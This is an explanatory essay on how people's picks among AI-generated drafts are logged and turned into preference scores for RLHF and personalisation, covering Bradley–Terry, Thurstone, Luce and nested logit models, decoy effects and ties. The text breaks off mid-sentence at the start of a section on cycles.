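# Choosing among generated drafts: how a person's picks train and personalise AI models

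## What happens when a person picks one of several drafts

A generative AI model, a program that writes text or makes images on request, can produce several outputs for the same request. Many products show two or more of them together and let the user choose. Developers log these choices and treat them as evidence of what people prefer. Many people's choices help train a single model that everybody uses, while one person's choices can help a system adapt to that person. Both uses depend on inferring a preference from a click, and it is hard to tell how much a single click reveals about a lasting taste.

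Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to write an email declining an invitation to a dinner she does not want to attend. The chatbot shows her two drafts side by side. The left one is short and blunt, thanking the host and stating that she cannot come. The right one is long and warm, with an apology, a compliment about the last dinner and a proposal to meet another week. She clicks the short one, deletes a word and sends it.

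Each email here is a *draft*, one of several outputs generated for the same request. The drafts shown together make up a *menu*, and her *pick* is the recorded act of selecting one of them. A pick from a menu of exactly two drafts is a *pairwise comparison*. A pick may reflect *utility*, a number standing for how much a given person values a given draft, which nobody observes and developers infer from picks. It may also reflect a *taste*, a disposition to prefer drafts with certain features across occasions and requests. The woman has a taste for short emails if she would still choose them next month, for other recipients and on other subjects.

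### What the system can log, and what it cannot see

When a person picks a draft, a system can log the request, both drafts, their order on the screen, which one she picked, how long she took and what she changed afterwards. Developers vary in what they keep. In Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models, the company keeps the prompt, every response option it showed, the vote, any written comment, and details of the model and its settings, according to Google's *Feedback* policy. The public log of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, contains less. The August 2024 release, used in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), includes the names of the two models, the vote, a scrambled identifier for the voter, the time, the language of the prompt and the length of each answer, but not the text of the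 prompt or answers. A researcher could use such a log to check whether somebody tends to prefer short answers, but not whether they tend to prefer warm ones.

A log can also include drafts that the user never saw. Google's help page *Export Gemini data* explains that the Gemini chatbot generates three drafts for each prompt and displays one by default, while the exported data includes all three. Treating the other two as rejected would assume a comparison that the user may never have made.

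Even a perfect log would not show why she picked the short email, how strongly she preferred it, or whether either email was any good. She would pick the short draft whether her utilities for the short and long drafts were 9 and 8 or −5 and −50. The time she took to choose is a poor measure of how strongly she preferred it, since a fast click can come from a clear preference or from not caring.

Some users dislike being asked to choose. *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, complains that ChatGPT asked for a choice between two practically identical answers, which differed in the capitalisation of the first word, and at other times between two wrong answers. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, another user reported deleting the chat whenever the question came up, so that person's preferences never reach the data.

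Votes on Chatbot Arena give some idea of how often both drafts are bad, because voters can choose "left is better", "right is better", "tie" or "both are bad". Chen and his co-authors analysed 1.26 million votes and found that 17.1% on average were for "both are bad". On a site with only the first two buttons, those voters would have had to pick a draft or leave without voting, and their picks would have looked like any others. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown. He adds that models can still learn from such data. That is true if the aim is to learn which kinds of answer are better, but the data is less useful for judging whether a chosen draft was good enough to use.

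A developer has to collect people's reasons for their picks separately. OpenAI did this in a project called CoVal, in which survey participants gave the criteria that might lead them to prefer one response to another for a given prompt.

### Picks and other kinds of feedback

If the woman had given the short email four stars out of five, she would have been rating it. A rating scores one draft against whatever standard the person has in mind, without needing a second draft for comparison. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down are a rating with two levels. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, giving either one can make the entire conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out of training.

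A person who accepts a single suggestion, such as a line of code that an editor proposes, is choosing between that suggestion and doing the work themselves, so the choice depends partly on how much they mind typing. Someone who wants a shorter email could also write "keep it short" instead of picking a shorter draft. That instruction names the feature they want, but leaves open whether they want it for this email or all of them.

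In practice, a comparison can be recorded as a number, like a rating. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023), a guide for people paid to judge chatbot answers, has them move a slider from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 8 (the second is much better). The scale has no midpoint, so a judge who thinks the answers are tied must still favour one by entering 4 or 5. The slider records the strength of a preference, but according to Lambert's textbook, developers have commonly reduced these scores to which answer won before training on them, which discards that information.

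### Where people pick

Much of the data comes from paid annotators. A developer writes detailed instructions, a vendor finds the workers, and batches of comparisons arrive weekly. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000. Under Lambert's 2023 instructions, annotators choose "whatever answer you personally find more useful". An annotator comparing the two emails has no real dinner to cancel, and so has to imagine wanting the email.

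Companies also ask their chatbots' users to choose between drafts. ChatGPT has shown two responses under a notice that the user is giving feedback on a new version, followed by "Which response do you prefer?" These users have a real need and usually want to get on with their task. Depending on the product, the company may train on the pick or only use it to compare two versions of a model, as Lambert notes.

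Midjourney and most other popular image generators return several pictures for each prompt, so choosing among drafts is part of ordinary use. Users pick the picture they want, without being asked a survey question.

The best-known public comparison site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes, and the site then reveals the models' names. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that their votes shape public leaderboards and that the company shares some of the feedback with model developers. Arena (2026) counted more than 82 million votes by June 2026. Each vote is a pick between two drafts, but the site mainly uses it to rank the models that wrote them.

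### One model for everybody, or one person's system

If the developer keeps the woman's pick, it can use it for *pooled training*, which means training one model on many people's choices without telling it who made them. Her pick is then one of a very large number, and if enough of them favour shorter refusals, the model writes slightly shorter refusals for everyone. The developer can instead use the pick for *personalisation*, which means adapting outputs to one identified person. Her next email then comes out short, and nobody else's changes.

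Conversations in consumer products help train the pooled model by default. Under the March 2026 version of its data policy, OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' data by default. Personalisation can work without picks. Gmail's "Help me write" drafts emails from requests such as "Decline the meeting on Thursday", and Google says the feature draws on the user's other emails and files to match their tone.

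The same pick is much better evidence for training a model on many people's choices than for personalising it to one person. Stray clicks largely cancel out over a million picks, but not over five, which may be all that a system has from one person. However, adding more people does not remove errors that most people share.

Pooling also raises the question of whose preferences are included. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, a team of about 40 contractors supplied the judgments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. In a preliminary check, labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to the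 older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. This offers some reassurance that the results extend to other contractors, but it doesn't show how well the model serves people who disagree with the majority.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning gives each of a program's attempts a numerical reward and adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the game's score, but nobody can write a formula that scores a tactful email. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains a second model to predict which drafts people prefer, and uses its predictions as the reward.

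InstructGPT is the standard example, and Ouyang and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains a language model to imitate them. For InstructGPT this took about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produces several drafts for each of a larger set of prompts (about 33,000), and contractors rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train a *reward model*, a network that gives any draft a score predicting which draft people would pick. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores fixes the probability that one draft beats the other.
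3. The language model writes fresh drafts for about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward drafts that score well. In this role the language model is called the *policy*: a probability distribution over outputs for each request.

The method is affordable because no person looks at the drafts in the third step while training runs. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. RLHF is now one of several training stages. The RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's text, places it alongside imitation of good answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. RLHF is used mainly for style and other qualities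 that are hard to quantify, and the two emails differ in these qualities.

### Why comparisons won out over ratings

The loop of comparisons, reward model and policy comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. People could also mark the clips as equally good. If they couldn't compare the clips, they could say so, and the researchers dropped the pair. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 such queries, in under an hour.

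They asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They reported this from experience and gave no measurement of it. In a related experiment, they replaced the human with the task's true reward and trained on either comparisons or exact totals. Comparisons did much better on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely in scale, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. The experiment supports comparisons as a training target for some tasks, but it didn't test how consistently people give scores.

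Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave a more practical reason for choosing pairwise votes in *Chatbot Arena*: it is hard to get so many users to apply the same grading rubric. Two people can both prefer the shorter of two emails even if one scores it 9 and the other scores it 6.

The best evidence that standards shift is more recent. Chen and colleagues looked only at models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of frozen models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it rose within individual voters as well as across the site. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. They explain this with a simple voting model, in which a voter perceives qualities *a* and *b* in the two answers and has a threshold *r* for what is acceptable. The voter rejects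 both when max(*a*, *b*) < *r*, and otherwise picks the better one. As people get used to better AI, *r* goes up (or they spot more flaws), and rejections become more common, but comparing *a* with *b* does not require a threshold. The voting model does not guarantee a steady split, because a higher threshold also changes which pairs get a decisive vote, so the lack of a trend is an empirical finding about Arena.

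This is a strong argument for comparisons if a developer is pooling labels over several years. It is less reassuring for anyone interested in one person, because the stable result was the split of votes in a group. A group can keep splitting 60 to 40 while many of its members change their minds in both directions.

### From a pick to a taste

A system has to go through four statements, each stronger than the one before, to get from the woman's click to the claim that she likes short emails. Training on many people's pooled picks can make some use of the early statements, but a system meant to write her next email needs all four.

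1. She picked the short draft. A log can establish this, provided that both drafts were on her screen and the click was hers.
2. She preferred it then. This fails if her finger slipped, if she took whichever draft stood on the left, or if she found the two equally good and wanted to be done.
3. She preferred it for a feature, namely its shortness. But the long draft also apologised, paid a compliment and proposed another date. If she had no wish to see the host again, the proposal alone could have put her off, and a long email without it might have won.
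4. She will prefer that feature again. Perhaps shortness did decide the matter, and perhaps only because this was a host she hardly knew. When she has to decline her sister's wedding, the short blunt draft may be the last thing she wants.

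## How a choice is turned into a score

The woman who clicked the short email might click the long one on another day. A choice model allows for this by using the utilities of the drafts on the menu to calculate the probability that she picks each one. Developers mostly use the model in reverse, starting from a record of picks and looking for the utilities that make that record most probable.

Suppose the chatbot adds a third email of medium length, and her utilities are 1 for the short email, 0.5 for the medium one and 0 for the long one. Nobody can observe these numbers, but assuming them lets us calculate how likely she is to pick each email. Under the model that most developers use, she picks the short email with probability 0.51, the medium one with probability 0.31 and the long one with probability 0.19 (these add to 1.01 because of rounding). If she chooses between only the short and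 medium emails, she picks the short one with probability 0.62.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The idea of a score with noise around it goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the American psychologist Louis Thurstone. He started from the fact that people are inconsistent. A judge who compares the same two samples of handwriting on several occasions does not always prefer the same one. Thurstone proposed that each sample produces a value in the judge's mind, that this value fluctuates around a most common level, and that the judge prefers whichever sample has the higher value at that moment. The most common level is the sample's scale value, *S*, which plays the part of utility here. His law links the scale values of two samples to how often one beats the other:

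S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two fluctuations, and *r* is the correlation between them. x₁₂ is the share of judgments won by sample 1, converted into a distance on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. It is 0 for a share of 50%, about 0.31 for 62% and about 2.33 for 99%.

The law includes the correlation *r* because a judge's mood can affect how both samples seem. A judge who feels generous may see more merit than usual in both, which makes *r* positive. Contrast has the opposite effect, because an unusually fine sample can make the other look worse. Thurstone thought that contrast had only a slight effect for complicated things such as handwriting and children's drawings, and that *r* could safely be set to zero for them. If the two standard deviations are also equal, the law simplifies to S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × σ × x₁₂. If a woman chose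 the short email over the medium one 62 times out of 100, the emails' scale values would then be about 0.44 standard deviations apart.

Thurstone spaced his scale so that the fluctuations would be normal, rather than discovering that they were. He admitted that he had no experimental proof that only this spacing would work, though the resulting values agreed closely with his data. He also didn't need a right answer to compare the judgments with. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* he points out that the proportions in his law are proportions of similar judgments, not of correct ones. The method therefore suits emails, which have no true quality that anyone could measure.

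### The Bradley–Terry model

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced a simpler formula in 1929, in a paper on tournament results, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry developed it in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Each player, or each draft, has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The three emails have strengths of 2.72, 1.65 and 1, so the short email beats the medium one with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.65), or 0.62.

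Utilities are the logarithms of these strengths. Written with utilities, the formula is:

P(draft 1 beats draft 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₂)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Bradley's later review, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the main areas of application. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI developers use the model. On a site such as Arena, the competitors are language models, and each gets one score across all prompts. In a reward model, the competitors are the drafts.

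The model also tightly restricts the pairwise probabilities. Fang and colleagues point out that *n* items have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of these probabilities, but the model describes them with only *n* − 1 free numbers. For ten drafts, it uses nine numbers to describe 45 pairs. In the email example, if the short email beats the medium one 62% of the time and the medium one beats the long one 62% of the time, the model implies that the short email beats the long one 73% of the time. A developer can therefore predict the result of a pair that the user has never seen. The prediction may be wrong, so the model can be tested against the user's actual choices.

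### From random noise to the logistic formula

Bradley and Terry's formula follows from the same model as Thurstone's law, but with a different kind of noise. The economist Daniel McFadden built on this connection in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974. In this model, each draft's total is its utility plus random noise, and the person picks the draft with the highest total. Economists call this a random utility model.

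The noise has to follow the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel noise term falls below a number *x* is exp(−exp(−*x*)), and its standard deviation is about 1.28. (Older works, including McFadden's, call it the Weibull distribution.) For the short and medium emails, with a gap *d* = u₁ − u₂, the derivation takes three steps:

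1. Suppose the short email's noise happens to be *e*. The short email wins if the medium email's noise is below *d* + *e*, which has probability exp(−exp(−(*d* + *e*))).
2. The noise *e* could have taken any value, so multiply that probability by the density of *e*, which is exp(−*e* − exp(−*e*)), and integrate over all values of *e*.
3. Substitute *t* = exp(−*e*). The integral becomes ∫ exp(−*t*(1 + exp(−*d*))) d*t*, with *t* running from 0 to infinity, and this equals 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)).

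The result is the Bradley–Terry formula, and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.62.

With all three emails on the menu, the short one only has to beat the better of its two rivals. The probability that both rivals' totals fall below *x* is the product of two Gumbel expressions:

exp(−exp(u₂ − x)) × exp(−exp(u₃ − x)) = exp(−(exp(u₂) + exp(u₃)) × exp(−x))

The right-hand side has the same form as the expression for one draft whose utility is log(exp(u₂) + exp(u₃)). For the medium and long emails together this comes to 0.97. The short email, with a utility of 1, therefore faces what amounts to one opponent with a utility of 0.97, and it wins with probability 0.51. The same reasoning works for a menu of any size:

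P(draft i) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(uₙ))

Heckman (2023), in *Conditional Logit Models*, identifies the two properties that make this work: the difference between two Gumbel variables follows the logistic curve, and the maximum of several is also Gumbel. The larger of two normal variables is not normal, so Thurstone's model, which uses normal noise, has no comparably simple formula for larger menus. McFadden's survey of the field, *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), reported that computing the probabilities for normal noise was easy with three options, demanding with four or five and impractical beyond that. Computers have improved since, but convenience was a major reason for choosing Gumbel noise, and nobody had measured the noise in people's heads and found that it had this shape.

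For pairs, Gumbel noise and normal noise with the same standard deviation give nearly the same probabilities unless the gap between the drafts' scores is very large. With a gap of 0.5, the probability that the higher-scoring draft is picked is 0.62 under Gumbel noise and 0.61 under normal noise. With a gap of 6, the lower-scoring draft is picked about one time in 400 under Gumbel noise and about one time in 2,100 under normal noise. Very few people give a system enough picks to detect the difference.

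### Luce's axiom and the ranking of whole menus

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without assuming any noise. He assumed that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available. When only the short and medium emails are offered, the odds of choosing the short one over the medium one are 0.62 to 0.38, or about 1.65. With three options, they are 0.51 to 0.31, again about 1.65.

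Luce's formula follows from his assumption that the odds between any two drafts are the same on every menu. One draft serves as a reference, and every other draft's strength is its odds against that reference. The probabilities on any menu are then proportional to the strengths, and the logarithms of the strengths are the utilities. McFadden notes that if the noise terms are independent and all have the same distribution, Gumbel noise is the only kind that leads to Luce's formula.

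In 1975 the statistician Robin Plackett applied the idea to complete rankings, and the result is now called the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of picks, in which the person picks the best draft, then the best of the rest, and so on. The probability that the woman ranks the emails short, medium, long is the probability that she picks the short one from all three, multiplied by the probability that she then picks the medium one from the remaining two, or 0.51 × 0.62 = 0.32.

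The second step needs its own assumption, because an axiom about picking the best option does not determine how people order the others. According to Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen's *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, Luce's choice axiom leads to the Plackett–Luce family only when combined with a separate postulate about ranking. Rankings made by discarding the worst email first could follow a different formula.

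Further arguments support the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) proposes a measure of how simple a model of paired comparisons is, and shows that Bradley–Terry is the simplest under plausible constraints. Fang and colleagues add that, among models that give each item the same average score, it has the greatest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond those averages. These are good reasons to start with the model when little is known, but even many derivations of the same formula aren't evidence that people choose emails that way.

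### One person who wavers, or many who disagree

Suppose a log contains 62 picks of the short email and 38 of the medium one. The picks could have come from one woman who chose 100 times and wavered, or from 100 people with firm preferences who chose once each. The model gives a gap of about 0.5 in both cases.

McFadden points out that the two situations are formally equivalent, and that economists find the second more appealing because everyone in it has fixed preferences and acts on them. In an article for Access Magazine, he describes his own models as starting from a distribution of tastes across people. By contrast, Thurstone's law applies first to one observer who judges each pair many times. He extended it to groups in which each person judges once, and called this safe "if the group is not split in some curious way" for or against particular features of the samples.

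A developer who trains one model for everybody may not care whether each person wavers or people have firm but different preferences. The difference matters a lot for predicting which draft the woman will pick for her next email. If everyone wavers, she has a 62% chance of picking the short draft. If people are firm, the 62% isn't any one person's probability, and she will pick either the short draft nearly always or the medium one nearly always. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs several picks from the same person, which a log without user identifiers cannot show, however long it is.

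### What a record of picks can determine

Adding 100 to all three utilities in the example doesn't change the probabilities, because the differences between the utilities stay the same. Picks can therefore be used to estimate these differences but not the utilities' absolute level, which is why we couldn't tell from the woman's click whether either email was any good. Statisticians usually fix the level by convention, for example by setting one draft's utility to 0 or making the utilities add up to 0.

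For the same reason, scores for different requests have no common zero. Picks can place two drafts on the same scale only if a chain of comparisons connects them, and no chain connects a refusal to a dinner invitation with a birthday poem, because people compare only drafts written for the same request. A reward model gives both drafts a score, but its developer could add 5 to the score of every poem without changing the predicted probability of any recorded pick. The picks therefore cannot show whether the poem is better than the refusal. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticises ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models because their scores reflect only relative preference, which makes it hard to set a threshold above which a draft is good enough. To address this, the paper adds labels that grade some drafts as good, normal or bad, information that comparisons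 do not contain.

The unit of measurement is a convention too. Doubling every utility and the noise leaves every pick unchanged, so a gap of 0.5 means half a unit on a scale whose noise has a standard deviation of 1.28. Thurstone faced the same limit. He explains in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* that each recorded judgment contains at least two fluctuations, and that a single fluctuation can never be recorded objectively by itself. He used the size of the fluctuations as his unit.

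This matters when a system compares people, because picks alone do not distinguish a weak preference from careless reading. Suppose a man likes the three emails as much as the woman does but reads them on a crowded train, so his noise is twice as large. He picks the short email over the long one 62% of the time, while she does so 73% of the time. A system that assumes standard noise concludes that he cares half as much about the difference, since a calm reader who really did care half as much would also pick the short email 62% of the time.

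### When one draft never loses

Suppose the woman chooses between a short and a long email three times and picks the short one every time. The usual way to estimate the gap between the emails' scores is maximum likelihood, which means taking the gap that makes her picks most probable. Three short picks in a row have a probability of 0.39 with a gap of 1, 0.86 with a gap of 3, and 0.9999 with a gap of 10. The probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so the estimate is infinite. If she had also picked the long email once, the estimate would have been log(3/1), or 1.10. For a single pair, the estimate is always the logarithm of wins divided by losses.

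For larger sets of drafts, Fang and colleagues cite a condition that L. R. Ford proved in 1957. Maximum likelihood estimates are finite only if, for every way of dividing the drafts into two groups, some draft in each group has beaten some draft in the other. A single pick fails this test because the winner has never lost, so maximum likelihood, taken literally, turns one click on a short email into an infinitely strong preference for that email.

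Estimates are also unreliable when one option wins nearly every comparison. One fewer win in 100 lowers the estimated gap from 4.60 to 3.89 if the option had 99 wins, but only from 0.20 to 0.16 if it had 55. Thurstone saw this problem in his own model and proposed giving less weight to extreme proportions.

The standard fix is a prior, a statement of which gaps were plausible before any picks came in. For example, a normal curve centred on 0 makes large gaps in either direction unlikely. The estimate is then the gap that best balances the prior against the picks. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, one pick of the short email gives an estimated gap of 0.40 and a predicted probability of 0.60 that she will pick the short one again. If the standard deviation is 3, the same pick gives a gap of 1.56 and a probability of 0.83. A ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the squared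 utilities from the quantity that the developer maximises, is mathematically equivalent to a normal prior.

Davidson and Solomon (1973), in *A Bayesian approach to paired comparison experimentation*, used another kind of prior, which has the same mathematical form as the data and so acts like a set of imaginary earlier comparisons. If the developer imagines that each email has already won once, one real pick puts the odds at 2 to 1, and three picks for the same email put them at 4 to 1.

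All of these methods give sensible numbers, but after one pick the number depends mostly on the prior, which is the developer's assumption. The pick determines whether the estimate rises or falls, but the size of the change depends largely on that assumption. With hundreds of picks the prior hardly matters, provided that both drafts have won a reasonable number of times.

### Picking one draft from three or more

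A pick from a larger menu, such as an image generator's, shows which option the person prefers but not how they rank the others. When the woman picks the short email from three, her full ranking might have been short, medium, long (probability 0.315) or short, long, medium (probability 0.191). The probability of the pick is the sum, 0.506. Swapping the utilities of the medium and long emails would not change that sum, so the pick gives no evidence about which of those two she prefers.

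Developers often want pairs because much of their software expects them. They can split the pick into "short beats medium" and "short beats long", which statisticians call rank-breaking. If these comparisons were made on separate occasions, the probability of short winning both would be 0.622 × 0.731, or 0.455. The actual probability of picking short from the three drafts is 0.506.

The difference arises because the same noise term for the short email affects both comparisons on this occasion. If she happens to be in the mood for short emails, that helps it against both rivals. Given that the short email has beaten the medium one, its chance of also beating the long one rises from 0.73 to 0.81. Treating the two wins as independent ignores this increase. The distortion is larger with four equally good drafts. Each draft wins a quarter of the time, but multiplying its one-half chances of beating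 each of the three others gives one eighth.

With plenty of data, and if the model holds, splitting has little effect on the accuracy of the estimated gaps. Among the menus of three where the short or the medium email won, the short one won 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.31) = 0.62 of the time. This is the same rate as in a real pair, so the estimates still converge on the right values.

Splitting a click into pairs matters more in small records, because it counts one click as several pieces of evidence. If the prior for each utility is a normal curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, one pick from three emails puts the winner 0.73 ahead of each loser, but splitting the pick into two pairs raises the gap to 0.88. Splitting also makes the developer too confident, because error margins shrink as the number of comparisons grows, and two pairs from the same click carry less information than two separate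 clicks. It also gives unwarranted influence to people who see large menus, since a click on a menu of eight becomes seven pairs and a click on a menu of two becomes only one. A developer can avoid these problems by storing the whole menu and using the formula for whole menus. If the log contains only the pairs, nobody can tell later which of them came from the same click.

### The premises

The scores in the example depend on four premises about the person who picks:

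1. Each draft has one score. For a given person and request, the utility of a draft is a single number, and it stays the same for all the picks in the record.
2. The noise is independent across drafts. Whatever happens to raise or lower the appeal of one draft on some occasion tells us nothing about the others, and each new occasion brings fresh noise of the same size.
3. Score differences fix the probability of a pick. Two drafts with utilities of 1 and 0.5 produce the same odds as two with utilities of 7 and 6.5, and the logistic curve gives the right probability for every gap.
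4. The rest of the menu is irrelevant. Adding or removing a third draft does not change the odds between the other two.

Some of the premises are more secure than others, and they overlap. If the noise is Gumbel, the fourth follows from the first two, so evidence that the menu matters is also evidence that single scores and independent Gumbel noise do not both hold. Independence was the first premise statisticians tried to drop. Two drafts that differ by one comma will appeal or fail to appeal together, so their noise can hardly be independent. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the resulting premise that the menu doesn't matter "quite unrealistic in many choice situations", and went back to normally distributed noise so that it could be correlated across options.

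## Choices that no single score explains

The premise that Wise and Hausman called unrealistic fails in a simple case. Suppose the chatbot offers the woman a formal email and a casual one, and she picks each half the time, so the two have equal utilities. The chatbot then adds a copy of the formal email with one word changed. Luce's rule predicts that she will pick each of the three equally good drafts a third of the time. But if she is choosing by tone, she still picks the casual email half the time and each formal email a quarter of the time.

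She picks the casual email from the larger menu twice as often as each formal one, so a developer who fits scores to those picks sets its utility log 2, or 0.69, above theirs. The fitted model then predicts that she would pick the casual email over a single formal one 67% of the time. The true figure is still 50%, because her liking for casual emails has not changed.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using two recordings of the same piece of music as the near copies. Later writers used a red bus and a blue bus instead. Economists call the premise that fails in these examples independence of irrelevant alternatives.

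### Near copies

The standard repair is the nested logit model, which sorts similar drafts into groups called nests. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how different the drafts within a nest are. For one casual email and two equally good formal ones, the model gives:

P(casual) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ)

With λ = 1 the nest has no effect, and the casual email gets the one third share that Luce's model predicts. Its share rises to 41% at λ = 0.5 and approaches half as λ approaches 0. However, the developer has to decide which drafts belong in the same nest, and it is simpler not to show near copies at all.

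Showing people only two drafts at a time prevents a third from distorting the result. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) finds that the problem is mild in ordinary training on pairs but seriously limits other ways of asking people for their preferences.

Some of the problem remains even when people compare drafts in pairs. Suppose the second formal email only corrects a typo in the first. The woman picks the corrected version 95% of the time when she compares the two, but she picks each of them over the casual email about half the time. No set of scores fits both facts, because the first requires the formal emails' scores to differ by 2.94 and the second requires them to be almost equal. Thurstone's law can fit both, because similar drafts share most of their noise and the shared part cancels when she compares them.

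Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes, treating related language models as near copies. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes between the two, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Across all pairs of versions of the same model, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning) were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted. For models that shared only a developer, the figure was 1.12. These errors are modest, since a multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% into 76%.

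They also tested larger menus, using four AI models as judges. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near copy of one of the other two shifted the log-odds between those two by 0.10 on average, in the direction Debreu's example predicts. If the near copy had taken all its picks from the answer it copied, as in the email example, the shift would have been 0.69. Within individual prompts, the average shift was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. In data from 1,396 people who rated two to four answers on one screen, the effect was clear for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

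### Decoys and compromises

Adding a similar draft can also make people more likely to pick the original. Suppose a chatbot offers a short email and a warm one, then adds a third that is slightly less warm than the second, longer and clumsier. Hardly anyone wants the third email, but it may make the warm one look better and lead some people to pick it over the short one. Consumer researchers call this the attraction effect, and the inferior option a decoy. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the classic design of Huber and colleagues (1982), in which the decoy is worse than one option in every respect but at least as good as the other in some respect.

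In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes the option that is now in the middle more attractive. If the chatbot adds a gushing, page-long refusal, the warm email becomes the middle choice and may be picked more often. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018) gives the usual shopping example, in which a buyer switches to a better, more expensive product once an even more expensive one appears.

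Nested logit cannot explain these cases. If each draft has its own utility and noise, and neither depends on the menu, a new draft can only take picks from the others. To let the warm email gain picks, a model has to make utilities depend on the other drafts on the menu, which takes far more data to estimate. A developer can avoid much of this problem by showing drafts two at a time.

Researchers have hardly tested these effects on people choosing among model-written drafts. *Instructed to Bias* and *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) both used language models as the choosers, and the second found attraction effects when models picked job candidates. The hiring paper also notes that in human studies a badly placed decoy can have no effect or the opposite one. Correcting a person's picks for an assumed decoy effect would therefore be unwise.

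### Two bad drafts, or two identical ones

A forced choice between two bad drafts fits the score model perfectly well, but the result is easy to misread. Economists add an outside option, which stands for whatever the person would do without the drafts, such as writing the email herself. If its utility is 0, the probability that she rejects both drafts is:

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + exp(u₁) + exp(u₂))

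She rejects both emails 21% of the time if the short and long ones have utilities of 1 and 0, and 94% of the time if the utilities are −3 and −4. Without a "neither" button, she would pick the short email 73% of the time in both cases. The button therefore shows how good the drafts are compared with writing the email herself, but it does not put different requests on one scale, because writing a refusal is easier than writing a birthday poem.

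Near copies also distort the predicted chance that a person will choose "neither". With one draft at −3, the formula predicts a 95% chance of rejection. With ten near copies of that draft, it predicts only 67%, although the extra copies give the person nothing new to use. Putting the drafts in one nest and "neither" outside it fixes this.

Identical drafts call for a "tie" button, because a forced pick between them records only chance or a habit such as clicking on the left. Fang and colleagues list two standard models that allow ties. The Rao–Kupper model (1967) assumes that a person calls a tie unless one draft's total exceeds the other's by at least some threshold *t*. With a utility gap *d*, the first draft wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(*d* − *t*))). The Davidson model (1970) instead gives the three outcomes these weights and divides each by their sum:

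first wins: exp(d/2); second wins: exp(−d/2); tie: ν

The number ν sets how readily the person calls a tie. The Rao–Kupper model with *t* = 0.69 and the Davidson model with ν = 1 both predict that identical drafts tie a third of the time. When the drafts' scores differ by 1 and the person picks a winner, the Davidson model gives the higher-scoring draft odds of 2.7 to 1, the same as Bradley–Terry, so a developer can drop the ties without biasing the estimated gap. The Rao–Kupper model gives odds of 3.7 to 1, and dropping the ties would inflate the estimated gap from 1 to 1.31.

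The treatment of ties also affects results in real data. When Bakshi and colleagues kept all ties and used Davidson's model, their multiplier for versions of the same model fell from 1.37 to 1.21. Ties made up 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 35% of votes between unrelated models, a difference that forcing a choice would have hidden.

### Cycles

Suppose the woman cares about brevity, warmth and clarity, and three emails rank as follows:

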